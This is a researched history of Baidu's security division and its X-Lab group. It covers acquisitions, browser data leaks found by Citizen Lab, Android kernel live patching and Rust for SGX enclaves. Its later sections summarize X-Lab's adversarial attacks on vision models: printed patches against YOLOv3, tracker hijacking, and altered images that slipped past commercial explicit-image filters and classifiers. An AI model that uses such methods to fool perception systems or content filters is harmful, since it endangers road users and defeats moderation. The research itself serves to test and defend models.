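# Baidu Security and its X-Lab research group: history and organization

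## How Baidu built a security division, 2010 to 2017

Baidu Security (百度安全) is the security division of Baidu, the Beijing company that runs China's most widely used search engine. In a 2021 filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange, Baidu called itself "a leading AI company with a strong Internet foundation" and said it had invested in AI since 2010. The security division protects Baidu's own systems and supplies products to others, some of them free. These products range from antivirus programs for home users to a service that protects business websites from attack. The division later had a research group, X-Lab, under the chief security scientist Tao Wei (韦韬).

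Most of the division's work in these years was systems security, the protection of operating systems, applications, devices and networks. Attackers in this field usually exploit a mistake in how someone wrote or configured a program, such as an updater that installs files without checking who made them. A programmer can fix the updater by adding the missing check. AI model security deals with trained models, programs that have learned from examples to recognize images, speech or text. A model can fail even when its code has no bug. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign may cause a driverless car's camera system to misread it as a speed limit sign, though a human driver would still recognize it. Researchers call an input altered on purpose to cause such a misreading an adversarial example. These errors are harder to repair because they come from what the model learned in training rather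 than from a particular line of code.

### First policies and first products

Baidu's 2020 data security report traces the company's efforts to a campaign against harmful content in 2010. Baidu followed this with a data security policy in 2012, a Security Committee in November 2015 and, in 2016, a white paper on the criminal underground, the market in which hackers and fraudsters sell their services. These dates come only from Baidu's own account, given years later. 2010 is also a generous starting point, since a campaign against harmful content is closer to moderation than to systems security. Baidu's security business became visible to outsiders in 2013.

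On 18 June of that year Baidu released its first security product, an antivirus program for personal computers. By October it had added Baidu Safeguard, which looked for Trojans (malicious programs disguised as useful ones) and also cleaned up the system, managed software and sped up the computer. Wang's *Baidu launches new safety product* (2013) reports that the company guaranteed its antivirus software would not steal users' personal information. Baidu soon entered its Windows products for independent testing. According to *Baidu*, a page by the antivirus testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, the company joined the laboratory's main test series in 2014.

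Baidu entered the phone security business by buying Dianxin, the developer of a tool for tuning Android phones, in late 2012. In December 2013 it released an upgraded version of the tool as Baidu Phone Protector, with virus detection and malware removal. By then, Dianxin's founder, Zhang Lei, headed Baidu's mobile security division. Lee (2013), in *Baidu Launches Baidu Phone Protector to Tap Mobile Security Market*, reported Zhang's estimate that more than 100,000 Android apps were infected, affecting over 14 million users and causing losses above 70 million yuan, or about $11 million. Zhang had a commercial interest in the estimate because he was promoting a security product. Lee also saw a commercial motive in Baidu's competition with Qihoo 360, which had angered several companies by suggesting that users uninstall their apps.

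Zhang also said that "Baidu Security Lab" had partnerships with dozens of security companies, including Kaspersky and Symantec. The name was therefore in use by the end of 2013, though Zhang's remark doesn't show what kind of team it referred to. Baidu researchers also appeared at conferences under this name.

Baidu reportedly bought a second mobile security firm, TrustGo, in 2013. No public source establishes whether TrustGo's staff or technology went into what became Baidu Security. In describing the phone product, Lee credits Dianxin and does not mention TrustGo.

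### Anquanbao, Ma Jie and the Cloudflare partnership

Baidu's move from consumer software to protection for businesses owed much to another purchase. In April 2015 it acquired Anquanbao, a start-up that protected websites from malware and from distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic from many machines so that real visitors cannot get through. Anquanbao ran its protection in the cloud, so customers did not need to install equipment. Neither side disclosed the price. The start-up's investors had included Alibaba and Tencent, two of Baidu's largest rivals, as well as Northern Light Ventures and the Beijing incubator Innovation Works. All of the investors exited through the sale, and Anquanbao became a wholly owned subsidiary of Baidu.

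The acquisition also brought Baidu Anquanbao's founder, Ma Jie, who had started the company in 2011. Ma had spent almost a decade at Rising, a leading Chinese antivirus company, and had also been technology chief at Innovation Works. Lee reported at the time of the sale that Ma would head Baidu's cloud security unit, and he held that post in September 2015. By March 2017 the press was calling him Baidu's head of cybersecurity. He was promoted between those two dates, but no public source gives the exact date or the reason.

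Lee put Baidu's share of the Chinese enterprise security market after the purchase at nearly 30 percent, which made it the largest company in the field. *Baidu levels up cloud services with greater security* (He, 2015) gives a similar estimate of roughly one-third, credited to the *New York Times*, but only for web security, a narrower market. Neither article explains how anyone measured the share. It seems safe to say that Baidu had become a large seller of website protection within a few months, but the percentages are less reliable.

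The partnership with Cloudflare, an American company, expanded the services Baidu could offer. Both companies place servers between a website and its visitors. A nearby server receives each request and answers it from a stored copy of the page, blocks it as part of an attack, or passes it on to the site. The method depends on servers close to the visitors. Cloudflare had few ways to reach visitors in mainland China quickly from abroad, and Baidu had data centers across the country. Under the agreement that Cloudflare (2015) announced on 13 September 2015, its customers gained access to 17 locations in China, out of 62 in its network. Cloudflare expected this to cut delays for visitors in China by more than 200 milliseconds.

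Baidu ran all services inside China and Cloudflare ran all services outside it, each under local law. Four days after the announcement, Baidu launched Cloud Acceleration 3.0, its own service for faster and safer access to websites across the Chinese border, and Ma Jie said Baidu alone was unlikely to excel in every part of cloud security.

Sources differ on when the partnership began. Citizen Lab's *Baidu's and Don'ts* (2016), a study of Baidu's web browser by a research group at the University of Toronto, says the partnership was formed in July 2014 and describes Cloud Acceleration as its product. The companies may have signed the agreement in 2014 and announced it a year later. Version 3.0 launched within days of the announcement, which fits that explanation but does not prove it.

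It is also unclear when "Baidu Security" became a business unit in its own right. Baidu had a mobile security division under Zhang Lei in December 2013 and a cloud security unit under Ma Jie in September 2015. In September 2016, Huanqiu's *百度总裁张亚勤掌舵技术研发 组成人工智能最强大脑* (2016) reported a reshuffle in which Baidu's president, Zhang Yaqin, took charge of all the company's technology. He would also continue to lead a group of "strategic-level" businesses, including security, cloud computing, health care, education and international operations. Security therefore had a place near the top of the company, and the word "continue" implies that it had been there for some time. Ma's wider title in 2017 suggests that Baidu had put the separate teams under one head by then, but no founding announcement has come to light to confirm this.

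### Faults in Baidu's own software

While Baidu was selling security to others, it was also distributing a browser that exposed its users' data. Citizen Lab reverse-engineered the Chinese versions of Baidu Browser for Android and Windows and recorded the data they sent to Baidu's servers. The Android version used no encryption when it sent the user's location, search terms and the address of every page visited, so anyone on the path between phone and server, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, could read them.

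Other data travelled in encrypted form, but the encryption gave little protection. When it started, the Android browser sent the phone's unique identification number and a list of nearby wireless networks, encrypted with a standard cipher. Every copy of the browser contained the same key, so anyone who extracted it could decrypt every user's data, and Citizen Lab published a short script that did so. The Windows version had a similar weakness. For each page the user viewed, it sent Baidu the full address and title, along with the hard drive's serial number and the network card's hardware address, which tied a person's reading to one machine. It did this even for pages opened over an encrypted connection.

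The updaters were worse, because they let an outsider run programs on the victim's machine. Software makers normally attach a digital signature to an update, and the installed program checks it before installing the update. Neither version of Baidu Browser made this check, so an attacker able to intercept the connection could send any file in place of an update. On Windows, the browser downloaded and ran the file without asking the user, as Citizen Lab showed with a harmless program that displayed a greeting. Android offered some protection because it refuses to replace an app with one that carries a different signature, and it asks before installing anything new. An attacker therefore had to trick the user into accepting a separate app. The researchers got as far as a prompt to install the game Angry Birds in place of a browser update.

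The problem went beyond the browser. Citizen Lab traced much of the Android leak to an analytics kit, code that Baidu offered to other developers for counting users and tracking their activity. The mobile security company Lookout searched its database for the kit and found it under 22,548 app names. That number overstates the kit's spread, since many names looked machine-generated. Still, 454 of the apps were in Google's store, including a file manager with at least 100 million installations, and 6,672 were in one popular Chinese store.

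Baidu's response was cooperative but incomplete. Citizen Lab notified the company on 26 November 2015, and a week later Baidu confirmed all the flaws and said that fixes would take at least three weeks. In January one of its security engineers asked for a delay in publication until 14 February, because the same flaws existed in several applications, and Citizen Lab agreed. Baidu also made clear that it would not encrypt what users typed into the address bar. Citizen Lab then tested the new versions:

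| Flaw | Android, January 2016 version | Windows, January 2016 version |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent at start-up and with each page view | Fixed: same data, now properly encrypted | Not fixed |
| Text typed into the address bar | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Updates without a signature check | Fixed: encrypted connection | Fixed: browser checks Baidu's signature |

The new Windows browser was worse than the old one in one respect, because it sent the hard drive's serial number and the network card's address unencrypted in the header of some messages. Where Baidu did fix the leak, the fix protected users from eavesdroppers, but Baidu itself still collected about as much data as before. Baidu answered further written questions on 22 February 2016, the day before Citizen Lab published. Baidu had received the warning in the same month that, by its own chronology, it created the Security Committee,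 but no source connects the two.

On 28 February 2017 Huorong, a Chinese antivirus company, reported that people who downloaded software from two Baidu sites were also getting malicious code. The code resisted removal by loading drivers, low-level components that run with the operating system's own privileges. Its operators could control it remotely and divert the user's traffic to web portals, shopping sites and advertising networks.

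Baidu responded within days. According to headlines collected in Anquanke's *【知识】3月4日* (2017), a daily digest of security news, the company admitted that the code was present, investigated and removed it, apologized to users, and blamed a third party for developing the downloader. If a third party did develop it, the fault was of a different kind from those in the browser, which came from Baidu's own design. But people had downloaded the software from Baidu's sites, and a third party's role in writing it does not explain how the code got past any checks Baidu made there.

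Outsiders had little way to judge those checks. Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores technology companies on what they publish about their policies, found in 2018 that Baidu disclosed less about security than any other internet and mobile company it rated. Baidu ran a program that rewarded people for reporting flaws, but set no public deadline for reviewing the reports. It published nothing about its internal oversight of security or its handling of data breaches. Baidu may still have had sound procedures that it did not disclose.

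### Hired hackers and the driverless car

Three weeks after Huorong's report, Ma Jie said publicly that hackers for hire had gone after Baidu's driverless-car technology. The articles that repeat the story credit an interview he gave to Bloomberg and add almost no evidence. IoT World Today's headline, *Gang of Hackers Tries to Steal Baidu’s Driverless Car Secrets* (2017), is stronger than the quotation beneath it. Ma said he knew that "someone tried to hire someone in the underground market to steal from us," which describes an attempt to commission a theft but does not establish that anyone broke into Baidu's systems. He also said he could not tell who the client was.

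The technology was plausibly worth stealing, because Baidu had been testing driverless cars since 2015, had obtained a permit for trials in California in 2016 and planned mass production for 2021. IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Tried to Steal Self-Driving Tech From China's Baidu* noted that accusations of theft were already being made in the industry, including some the month before that involved Waymo, Google's driverless-car spin-off. The danger Ma described was still a systems security problem, keeping intruders away from files. The article did not discuss whether someone could fool the car's vision with a doctored road sign.

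On the same occasion, Ma said Baidu was supporting Blue Lotus, a team of student hackers at Tsinghua University who looked for flaws with permission. He reasoned that students who found "the right way" would mean fewer enemies later. He also said Baidu had joined Tencent and Alibaba against what he called the underground industry. Rafia (2017), in *Gang of “Hackers-for-Hire” Tried to Steal Baidu’s Self-Driving Car Secrets*, wrote that the attempt had prompted Baidu to enlarge its security team, but Ma did not say this in any of his published remarks. When Business Insider published *Hackers reportedly tried to steal self-driving car secrets from Baidu*, Baidu had not answered questions about when the attempt took place or which part of the technology the hackers wanted.

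## X-Lab's people, sites and systems research, 2015 to 2019

Baidu set up X-Lab while Ma Jie was building up its website protection business. Tao Wei had spent his career on flaws in ordinary software, and most of the group's early work was in systems security.

### Tao Wei's path to Baidu

Wei, who also goes by Lenx Wei, was an associate professor at Peking University and a visiting project scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to a conference biography, InfoconDB's *Dr. Wei (Lenx) Tao*, he also co-organized BitBlaze, a Berkeley group that analyzed compiled programs without their source code. Much of his research in these years dealt with memory corruption, in which a bug lets a program read or write memory it should not access. Attackers use such bugs to take over programs. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Tao Wei 0002*, lists four papers between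 2010 and 2013 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's leading conferences. According to his Black Hat speaker page, *Tao Wei*, his team's first four papers at the symposium were also the first from China.

Wei then joined FireEye, an American security company, and led its research on mobile security. He was still there on 6 August 2015, when Fortune (2015) reported that he and his colleague Yulong Zhang had shown how hackers could remotely steal fingerprints from Android phones that have fingerprint scanners. Both had moved to Baidu by 2 May 2016, when the Android Open Source Project (2016), through which Google publishes Android's code, credited "Yulong Zhang and Tao (Lenx) Wei of Baidu X-Lab" with reporting a flaw.

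That credit is the earliest dated mention of X-Lab found so far, and Baidu seems never to have announced a founding date. Researchers usually report a flaw weeks or months before Google publishes it, so the group probably existed by early 2016. Later biographies can mislead on this point. *Dr. Tao Wei*, a 2019 HITB GSEC conference page that calls Wei the head of X-Lab, skips his time at FireEye between Peking University and Baidu.

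### X-Team, X-Lab and Baidu Security Lab

Baidu had a team of bug hunters before Wei arrived. Google's lists of thanks, in the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Acknowledgements* (2015), name three members of "Baidu X-Team" for 2014 and one for 2015. Microsoft credited Huang Zheng (Zheng Huang in Western order) with a run of flaws in its browsers in late 2015. The names then shifted from year to year:

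| Date | Researcher | Name of the group | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Wang Tao, Wang Yu, Zhang Dong Hui | Baidu X-Team | Google's thanks |
| Late 2015 | Huang Zheng | Baidu Scloud XTeam | Microsoft's thanks |
| Late 2015 | Li Kemeng | Baidu Security Team (x-Team) | Microsoft's thanks |
| August 2016 | Huang Zheng, Li Kemeng | X-Lab | Baidu press release |
| December 2016 | Li Kemeng | Baidu Security Lab | Microsoft's thanks |
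| 2019 | Huang Zheng, as head | Baidu Security Lab X-Team | Black Hat speaker page |
| 2020 | Ye Zhang | Baidu Security Lab X-Team | Black Hat speaker page |

A later edition of Google's list, the Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Acknowledgements* (2017), gives the affiliation of Wei and two colleagues as "Baidu X-Lab (百度安全实验室)". The Chinese means "Baidu Security Lab", so in 2017 the two names referred to the same group. X-Team was most likely a team inside it, which would explain how Huang could be in X-Lab in 2016 and head the X-Team of Baidu Security Lab in 2019 without changing jobs. The Chinese name may be older than the group, since Zhang Lei, the head of Baidu's mobile security division, had already spoken of a "Baidu Security Lab" in 2013. It is unknown whether Wei's lab grew out of that one.

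Baidu's X-Lab is unrelated to two groups with similar names at other Chinese companies. Tencent's Xuanwu Lab uses the web address xlab.tencent.com, and Google thanked the lab's members separately from Baidu's in 2016 and 2017. QiAnXin, a Beijing security company, has a group called XLab.

### Staff and sites

X-Lab had staff in Beijing and at Baidu USA, the company's subsidiary in Sunnyvale, California, but it is hard to tell who worked at which site. The group's main papers give the affiliation as "Baidu X-Lab", with no city. Black Hat's 2018 speaker page, *Tao Wei*, lists Wei at "X-Lab, Baidu USA", but dblp lists him in Beijing.

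Patents hint at where some of the researchers worked. Patent Leaderboard's *Tao Wei* lists eight that he received in 2021, seven under Baidu USA and one under a Baidu company in Beijing. Yulong Zhang was a co-inventor on five of the eight, Yueqiang Cheng on three and Yu Ding on two, so all three had ties to the American side. This doesn't prove that they worked there, because a company can file a patent through any of its subsidiaries. Chenfu Bao and Huang Zheng do not appear on these patents, and it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that they worked in Beijing.

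Their research subjects are much better documented. Zhang studied mobile malware and designed defenses against it. Bao led a team that worked on phones, connected devices and the Linux kernel, according to InfoconDB's *Chenfu Bao*. Huang had become known for finding flaws in Chrome, Safari and Microsoft's browsers, and by 2019 was responsible for research on autonomous driving security, according to Black Hat's *Zheng Huang*.

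Ding, a senior security scientist, and Cheng both worked on enclaves, protected areas of memory inside a processor. Ding wrote papers with Wei from 2010 onward, so they probably knew each other at Peking University. Mingshen Sun wrote a 2016 paper with Wei on tracking how private data moves through Android apps, then joined the enclave work. The group's other research included disguising the code of iPhone apps with millions of users, spotting devices that fraudsters use, and finding bugs automatically.

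### Las Vegas, August 2016

Baidu presented the group to an international audience at Black Hat and DEF CON, two hacker conferences held back to back in Las Vegas. On the evening of 3 August, it flew 45 drones that spelled out "HACKFUN" and "BAIDU". Baidu's account of the week, *Baidu Blue-Lotus Finishes 2nd at DEFCON, Shows China's Strength in Network Security* (PR Newswire, 2016), is promotional but detailed. Microsoft had listed its 100 leading bug finders on a wall at Black Hat. Huang ranked 8th, the highest of anyone in China, and Li Kemeng ranked 82nd.

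Wei and Zhang had also found a flaw that let an intruder take full control of any Pebble smartwatch, of which there were millions. Baidu said the problem affected every smart device built on the same family of ARM chips. The headline result was a student team's second place in DEF CON's hacking contest, behind the American team PPP. The team combined Blue-Lotus, which Baidu supported, with another Chinese team, 0OPS.

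In his own talk that week, Wei called Android's security problem "the blood cancer of the Android OS" and presented a method that Baidu said could fix 99.4 percent of known flaws in the Android kernel. Two colleagues had already presented the method in May, so the group had been working on it almost from the start.

### Patching phones that their makers have abandoned

The kernel, the core of an operating system, keeps apps separate and controls access to the hardware, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole phone. Google fixes kernel flaws regularly, but many of the fixes never reach users. Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Android Kernel Live Patching* (2017) that Google or the phone's maker must write and test a patch, each carrier must test it again for its own network, and the user must then install it. Makers would rather sell new phones and often stop updating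 a model within a year.

X-Lab could measure the result because Baidu's app was on so many phones. With users' consent, the team collected kernel versions and build dates from 30 million devices and compared them with the dates when two well-known flaws became public. In November 2016, 30 percent of the devices were still potentially vulnerable to a flaw disclosed 14 months earlier, and 47 percent to one disclosed eight months earlier.

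An outside company that wants to patch Android phones must deal with thousands of slightly different kernels. Many makers do not release their source code, although the kernel's license requires it, so existing tools that build patches from source code are of little use. Researchers from X-Lab and Florida State University collected 1,139 kernels from 520 phone models by Samsung, Huawei, LG, Oppo and Google. About 80 percent of the functions that appeared in more than ten kernels existed in four versions or fewer, so a patch for one kernel should suit many others after small changes.

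Their system, KARMA, puts a filter in front of the faulty code instead of rewriting it. For example, Towelroot, a popular tool for taking control of Android phones, exploited a kernel function that should receive two different values but never checks that they differ. KARMA's patch makes the function return an error code if the values are the same. The kernel already has code to handle such errors, so it keeps running. A patch may read the kernel's memory but not write to it, which limits the damage a bad patch could do.

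KARMA fits a patch to a new kernel in several steps:

1. Engineers write a reference patch for one kernel, usually by translating the official fix.
2. KARMA looks for the vulnerable function in the new kernel by name. If a maker has renamed the function or merged it into another, KARMA looks for code with the same callers and the same calls to other functions.
3. It compares the two functions by symbolic execution, a technique that runs code on symbols instead of actual numbers. This yields formulas for what each function writes to memory, which functions it calls and what it returns. If the formulas match, the functions do the same job, even if the compiled instructions look different. The comparison took 12.5 seconds on average.
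4. The formulas also show where the new kernel keeps the values that the patch must check. KARMA adjusts the patch, signs it and uploads it to a server.
5. The phone downloads the patch, checks the signature, the phone model and the kernel version, and inserts a jump from the vulnerable function to the filter. The user does not have to restart the phone.

The team first examined 76 critical kernel flaws from the previous three years to see how many such filters could stop. It found that the filters could block 71, or 93.4 percent, under KARMA's restrictions. The other five needed conventional patches, which can change anything in the kernel and therefore must be reviewed by hand.

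They then used 13 of the flaws to test how well patches carried over between kernels. KARMA sorted the kernels into groups in which the vulnerable function behaved alike, so that one version of the patch might serve a whole group. It never needed more than six groups for any flaw. The largest group held 99.3 percent of the kernels for the Towelroot flaw, but less than half for three of the 13 flaws. The team compared kernel files for this test, and the figure of 520 models counts phones whose software it analyzed. It ran the speed tests on a single model, Google's Nexus 5. The reported slowdown of under 1 percent includes an estimate for a minute of web browsing in which a patch would run about 110,000 times.

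Baidu's 99.4 percent is hard to reconcile with these results. The 2016 release gives no method for the figure beyond the words "according to statistics". It cannot come from the paper's 76 flaws, since fixing 75 of them would give 98.7 percent and fixing all of them 100. Baidu may have counted a larger set of flaws or included the unrestricted patches. Because the release doesn't list what Baidu counted, the paper's 93.4 percent is the better figure for what KARMA could do safely.

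Even that figure depends on KARMA being installed on the phone. KARMA needs deep access to the system, so either the maker must preinstall it or the user must root the phone. Rooting means breaking the phone's built-in protections, often through a kernel flaw of the kind KARMA is meant to block. Chen and colleagues also acknowledged that patches that skip the makers' and carriers' tests could make phones unstable. KARMA lets users disable a faulty patch by holding down a key while restarting the phone.

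Engineers still had to write each reference patch. Zhang, Bao and several others from the original project worked on that problem with new collaborators. *Automatic Hot Patch Generation for Android Kernels* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes their tool, which generated correct patches for 55 real kernel flaws.

### Rust inside the enclave

In its other large systems project, X-Lab assumed that the kernel could not be trusted at all. Intel's Software Guard Extensions, or SGX, let a program set aside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects from everything outside it, including the operating system. A company could use one to process medical records on a rented server without exposing them to the server's owner. The programmer splits the application into a part that handles secrets, which runs inside the enclave, and a part that runs outside. Data passes between them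 only through entry points that the programmer defines.

The processor protects an enclave from outside access but does nothing about bugs in the code inside. Programmers usually wrote that code in C or C++, which let a program write past the end of a block of memory or use a block it has already freed. An attacker can send malformed data through a legitimate entry point, trigger such a bug and make the enclave leak its secrets. In a QCon talk on the project, Yu Ding listed the standard attacks on C programs and said that each also worked inside an enclave.

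X-Lab responded by letting programmers write enclave code in Rust. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could misuse it, catching most of these bugs before the program runs. Ding, Cheng, Zhang, Wei and others presented the first version as a poster at CCS, a leading security conference, in 2017. The full paper followed in 2019, and eight of its ten authors were from X-Lab. Its lead author, Huibo Wang of the University of Texas at Dallas, did most of the work as an intern at X-Lab.

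In *Towards Memory Safe Enclave Programming with Rust-SGX*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) put a Rust layer on top of Intel's large toolkit for enclave programs instead of rewriting everything. The toolkit already included fast encryption routines written partly in assembly language. This design left a risk of memory errors where safe Rust code calls unsafe C code. The team reviewed Intel's functions by hand and found that none of them freed or held on to memory belonging to the caller, but some passed their own memory to the Rust side, which needs careful handling. The team therefore modeled the boundary between the Rust and C code and proved mathematically that calls across it preserve memory safety.

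Rust added less than 5 percent overhead to SGX's own functions, compared with the same operations in Intel's toolkit. That figure excludes the overhead of running code in an enclave. Rust does not fix bugs in Intel's toolkit, and programmers can switch off its checks in sections they mark as "unsafe". It also does not stop side-channel attacks, in which an outsider infers secrets from traces such as patterns of memory use.

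### Alliances and open-source projects

KARMA was part of OASES (Open Adaptive Security Extensions), a Baidu project for quickly patching phones and other connected devices. In November 2017, Baidu, Huawei and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched a device-security alliance also called OASES. An alliance suited KARMA because phone makers had to install it. In August 2017, Chen and colleagues wrote that they were working with several makers to put KARMA on future phones, but they did not say how many phones carried it.

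X-Lab published the code for Rust SGX, and Wang and colleagues reported that outside developers had been using it since 2017. According to his biography, Wei started two more open-source projects, OpenRASP and MesaLock Linux. OpenRASP runs inside a web application and monitors it for attacks as they happen. MesaLock Linux is a version of Linux whose programs outside the kernel are written in memory-safe languages such as Rust and Go. It still uses the ordinary Linux kernel, written mostly in C, so it does not address the kind of flaw that KARMA was built to block.

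Apache Teaclave's documentation page *Run Rust SGX Applications in Mesalock Linux* is now on a website of the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Rust SGX is therefore now part of Teaclave, the foundation's project for computing inside enclaves. MesaTEE, X-Lab's platform for processing confidential data in enclaves, probably also moved to the foundation and became the core of Teaclave, though the page covers only Rust SGX and MesaLock.

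## The turn to the security of AI models, 2017 to 2020

X-Lab's research on AI models became public in 2018. AdvBox, its toolbox for testing them, has had a public code repository since 8 August 2018, according to *Advbox Family*, an entry in the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms. *Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) cites a version from March 2018. Work probably began before that, perhaps in 2017, but no dated result from that year has been found. The group continued its systems projects alongside the new research.

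### Why a systems security group took it up

Baidu's driverless cars relied on models to interpret the road. In December 2018, Baidu's project page *AdvBox* (2018) named driverless cars and face recognition as fields in which fooling a model could have serious consequences. Three months earlier, in Synced's interview *Baidu President Ya-Qin Zhang Talks AI Security* (2018), Baidu's president, Zhang Yaqin, had said that image-recognition networks could be very sensitive to changes in angle, position and size. Baidu's researchers were simulating attacks and looking for a defense immediately after each one. Outsiders had also attacked the model in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driverless-car platform, and shared code for defending it. In Zhang's opinion, this had made Apollo "very robust".

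Cloud computing gave Baidu, which was in both the cloud and security businesses, another reason to study the security of AI models. Companies had begun to rent image recognition from cloud providers instead of training their own models, and Goodman and colleagues complained that neither cloud companies nor traditional security companies paid much attention to attacks on these services.

Baidu may have given the job to X-Lab because of the researchers' experience, though it does not seem to have explained the choice. Yunhan Jia had written his doctorate at the University of Michigan on the security of phones, connected devices and autonomous vehicles. At X-Lab he worked on memory safety and model security for driverless cars, according to InfoconDB's *Perception Deception* (2018). Zhenyu Zhong, of Baidu USA, had used machine learning at Microsoft and McAfee to detect malware and spam.

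Liu Yan, who published as Dou Goodman, led a second team in Beijing and started AdvBox. InfoconDB's *Liu Yan (Dou Goodman)* describes his colleague Hao Xin as a longtime developer of Baidu's security products and Wang Yang as a face recognition specialist who maintained AdvBox. Junfeng Xiong co-wrote the AdvBox paper. Tao Wei is listed as an author on work by both teams, including the three 2019 papers described below.

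### Printed patches at Black Hat Europe

On 6 December 2018 Zhong, Jia, Wei and Weilin Xu, a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, presented "Perception Deception" at Black Hat Europe. Researchers already knew how to fool a model by changing a digital image, but those changes could fall anywhere in the picture, including the sky, which an attacker on a real road cannot alter. Whether an attacker could tamper with the camera's video was debated. The X-Lab team instead used printed patches to alter the objects in front of the camera.

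The team attacked YOLOv3, a freely available object detector that draws boxes around the objects in an image and names them. It recognizes 80 classes of object, including people, cars and stop signs. The team showed that a patch could make YOLOv3 report an object that was not there, or miss every object of a chosen class.

In the slides for *Perception Deception* (Zhong, Jia and colleagues, 2018), the researchers reported having white-box access, meaning that they knew the model's entire internal structure. They designed the patches to tolerate changes in distance and angle, color errors from printers and cameras, and slightly careless placement. Their answer to changing light was to "get a stable environment", so the demonstration left out glare and dusk. The slides include no success rate, and the researchers said that the talk did not target any commercial driving system. They concluded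 that physical attacks were possible "with careful setup" and that defense was hard.

It is unclear how much the team tested the patches outside a laboratory. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the work as indoor experiments in one passage and credits it with "real-world car testing" in another.

### From the detector to the tracker

That 2019 paper started from a weakness in the earlier research, including X-Lab's own. A detector examines each video frame separately, but a car also has to work out where the objects around it are heading. A second program, the tracker, links the detections into paths, which the car uses to plan its route. Fooling the detector therefore affects the route only if the error gets through the tracker.

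When a camera films a car ahead at 30 frames per second, the tracker stores the car's position and velocity. Before each new frame, it predicts where the car should be, then looks for a detected box that overlaps with that prediction. If it finds one, it corrects the stored position and velocity. If the detector misses the car, the tracker moves the stored position forward at the last known velocity and waits for the next match.

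The tracker uses two thresholds to filter out brief errors. At the settings recommended for this frame rate, it adds a new object only after the detector has found it in six frames, or a fifth of a second. It deletes an object only after 60 frames without a match, or two seconds. An attack that only hides the car must therefore succeed in 60 consecutive frames.

Jia and colleagues expressed this as a required success rate of more than 98 percent, because fooling 59 frames out of 60 is not enough. If each frame were an independent trial, even an attack that worked on 98.3 percent of frames would fool 60 in a row only about 36 percent of the time. The best road test the paper cites reached 72 percent, at a steady 30 km/h, and at that rate an attack would almost never fool 60 frames in a row.

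The researchers found that a small error in position did more damage than a missing detection. They made the detector lose the car's real bounding box and report a similar one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to accept it as the same car. The tracker then stored a false sideways velocity. By the time the detector recovered, the predicted position could be too far from the real car for the tracker to match them. The false track drifted on for up to two seconds. The tracker treated the real car as a new object, so it left the car out of its output for a fifth of a second.

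This could make a parked car appear to pull out, which might cause an emergency stop. It could also make the car ahead appear to leave the lane, which might cause a collision. The collision risk seems smaller at these settings, since a car at 30 km/h covers only about 1.7 meters in a fifth of a second. The team did not test how a driving system would react.

To test the attack, the team sampled 100 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving videos, and picked 20 that suited the two scenarios. On average, the attack needed to fool the detector for only two or three consecutive frames. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the object succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. A single frame was enough in 30 to 50 percent of cases at two common tracker settings. Parked cars were easier targets than moving ones because the false motion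 differed more from their real motion relative to the camera.

The researchers ran all of these tests on recorded video, without printing a patch or driving a car, and they again had full access to YOLOv3. They cited Apollo as a real system with this general type of tracker, but tested their own version. The 98 percent requirement also depends on the recommended thresholds. Jia and colleagues noted that real systems usually use lower ones, and with the lowest pair they tried, hiding an object for five frames was enough. Their broader point, that researchers who measure only detection errors can misjudge the danger to a car, holds at either setting. The paper appeared in 2020 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

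### Tests on commercial image services

Online crime also led X-Lab to test models whose internals it could not see. Advertisers who hide web addresses in pornographic pictures may have to get past a nudity filter and a text reader at the same time. Zhang had told Synced that adversarial examples were of no use for large-scale attacks, but these advertisers post images in bulk.

The early stages of most vision models detect simple features, which differ little between models for reading text and models for identifying animals. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes altering images to reduce the contrast between a model's internal responses, so that the later stages have less to recognize. The researchers prepared the images on a public model and submitted them to four Google services, without using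 feedback from Google. They changed each color value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The table shows results for images prepared on VGG-16, an older public model. A score of 100 means Google's results matched those for the original images, so lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Google service | Best earlier method | X-Lab's method |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the main subject | 39 | 23 |
| Finding objects | 36.5 | 32.9 |
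| Flagging explicit images | 57 | 35 |
| Locating text | 29.9 | 20.9 |
| Reading words | 15.9 | 4.1 |

Google's filter missed 65 percent of the explicit images altered with X-Lab's method, compared with 43 percent for an older method. When the team prepared the images on a different public model, its method again did best on every measure except locating text, where an older method was slightly ahead. The team tested only 100 images from each collection. It also treated Google's answers for the original images as correct, so the scores measure how often those answers survived the alterations, not whether they were correct. A follow-up, *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), added a mathematical argument that the method weakens any internal signal that a feature is present, whatever the model's task.

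The Beijing team showed that much cruder changes could also fool image classifiers. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, argued that keeping a model in the cloud gave "a (false) sense of security". Outsiders could not inspect the model, and the usual workaround could take about 100,000 queries per image. Goodman and Wei instead took 100 photographs of cats and added random noise, rotated them, removed color or blended them with another picture. They counted an escape whenever a service's top result was not "cat".

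| Service | Original cats labeled correctly | Escapes after noise, rotation or color change | Escapes after blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

Microsoft's 100 percent overstates the effect, because its service got 42 of the cat photographs wrong before anyone altered them. The rates also appear to come from the most damaging settings. Blending approached complete success only when the original photograph made up 10 to 20 percent of the result, and the researchers relied on their own judgment that a person could still see the cat. Amazon's service did better against simple changes, so the researchers guessed that it cleaned up images before classifying them.

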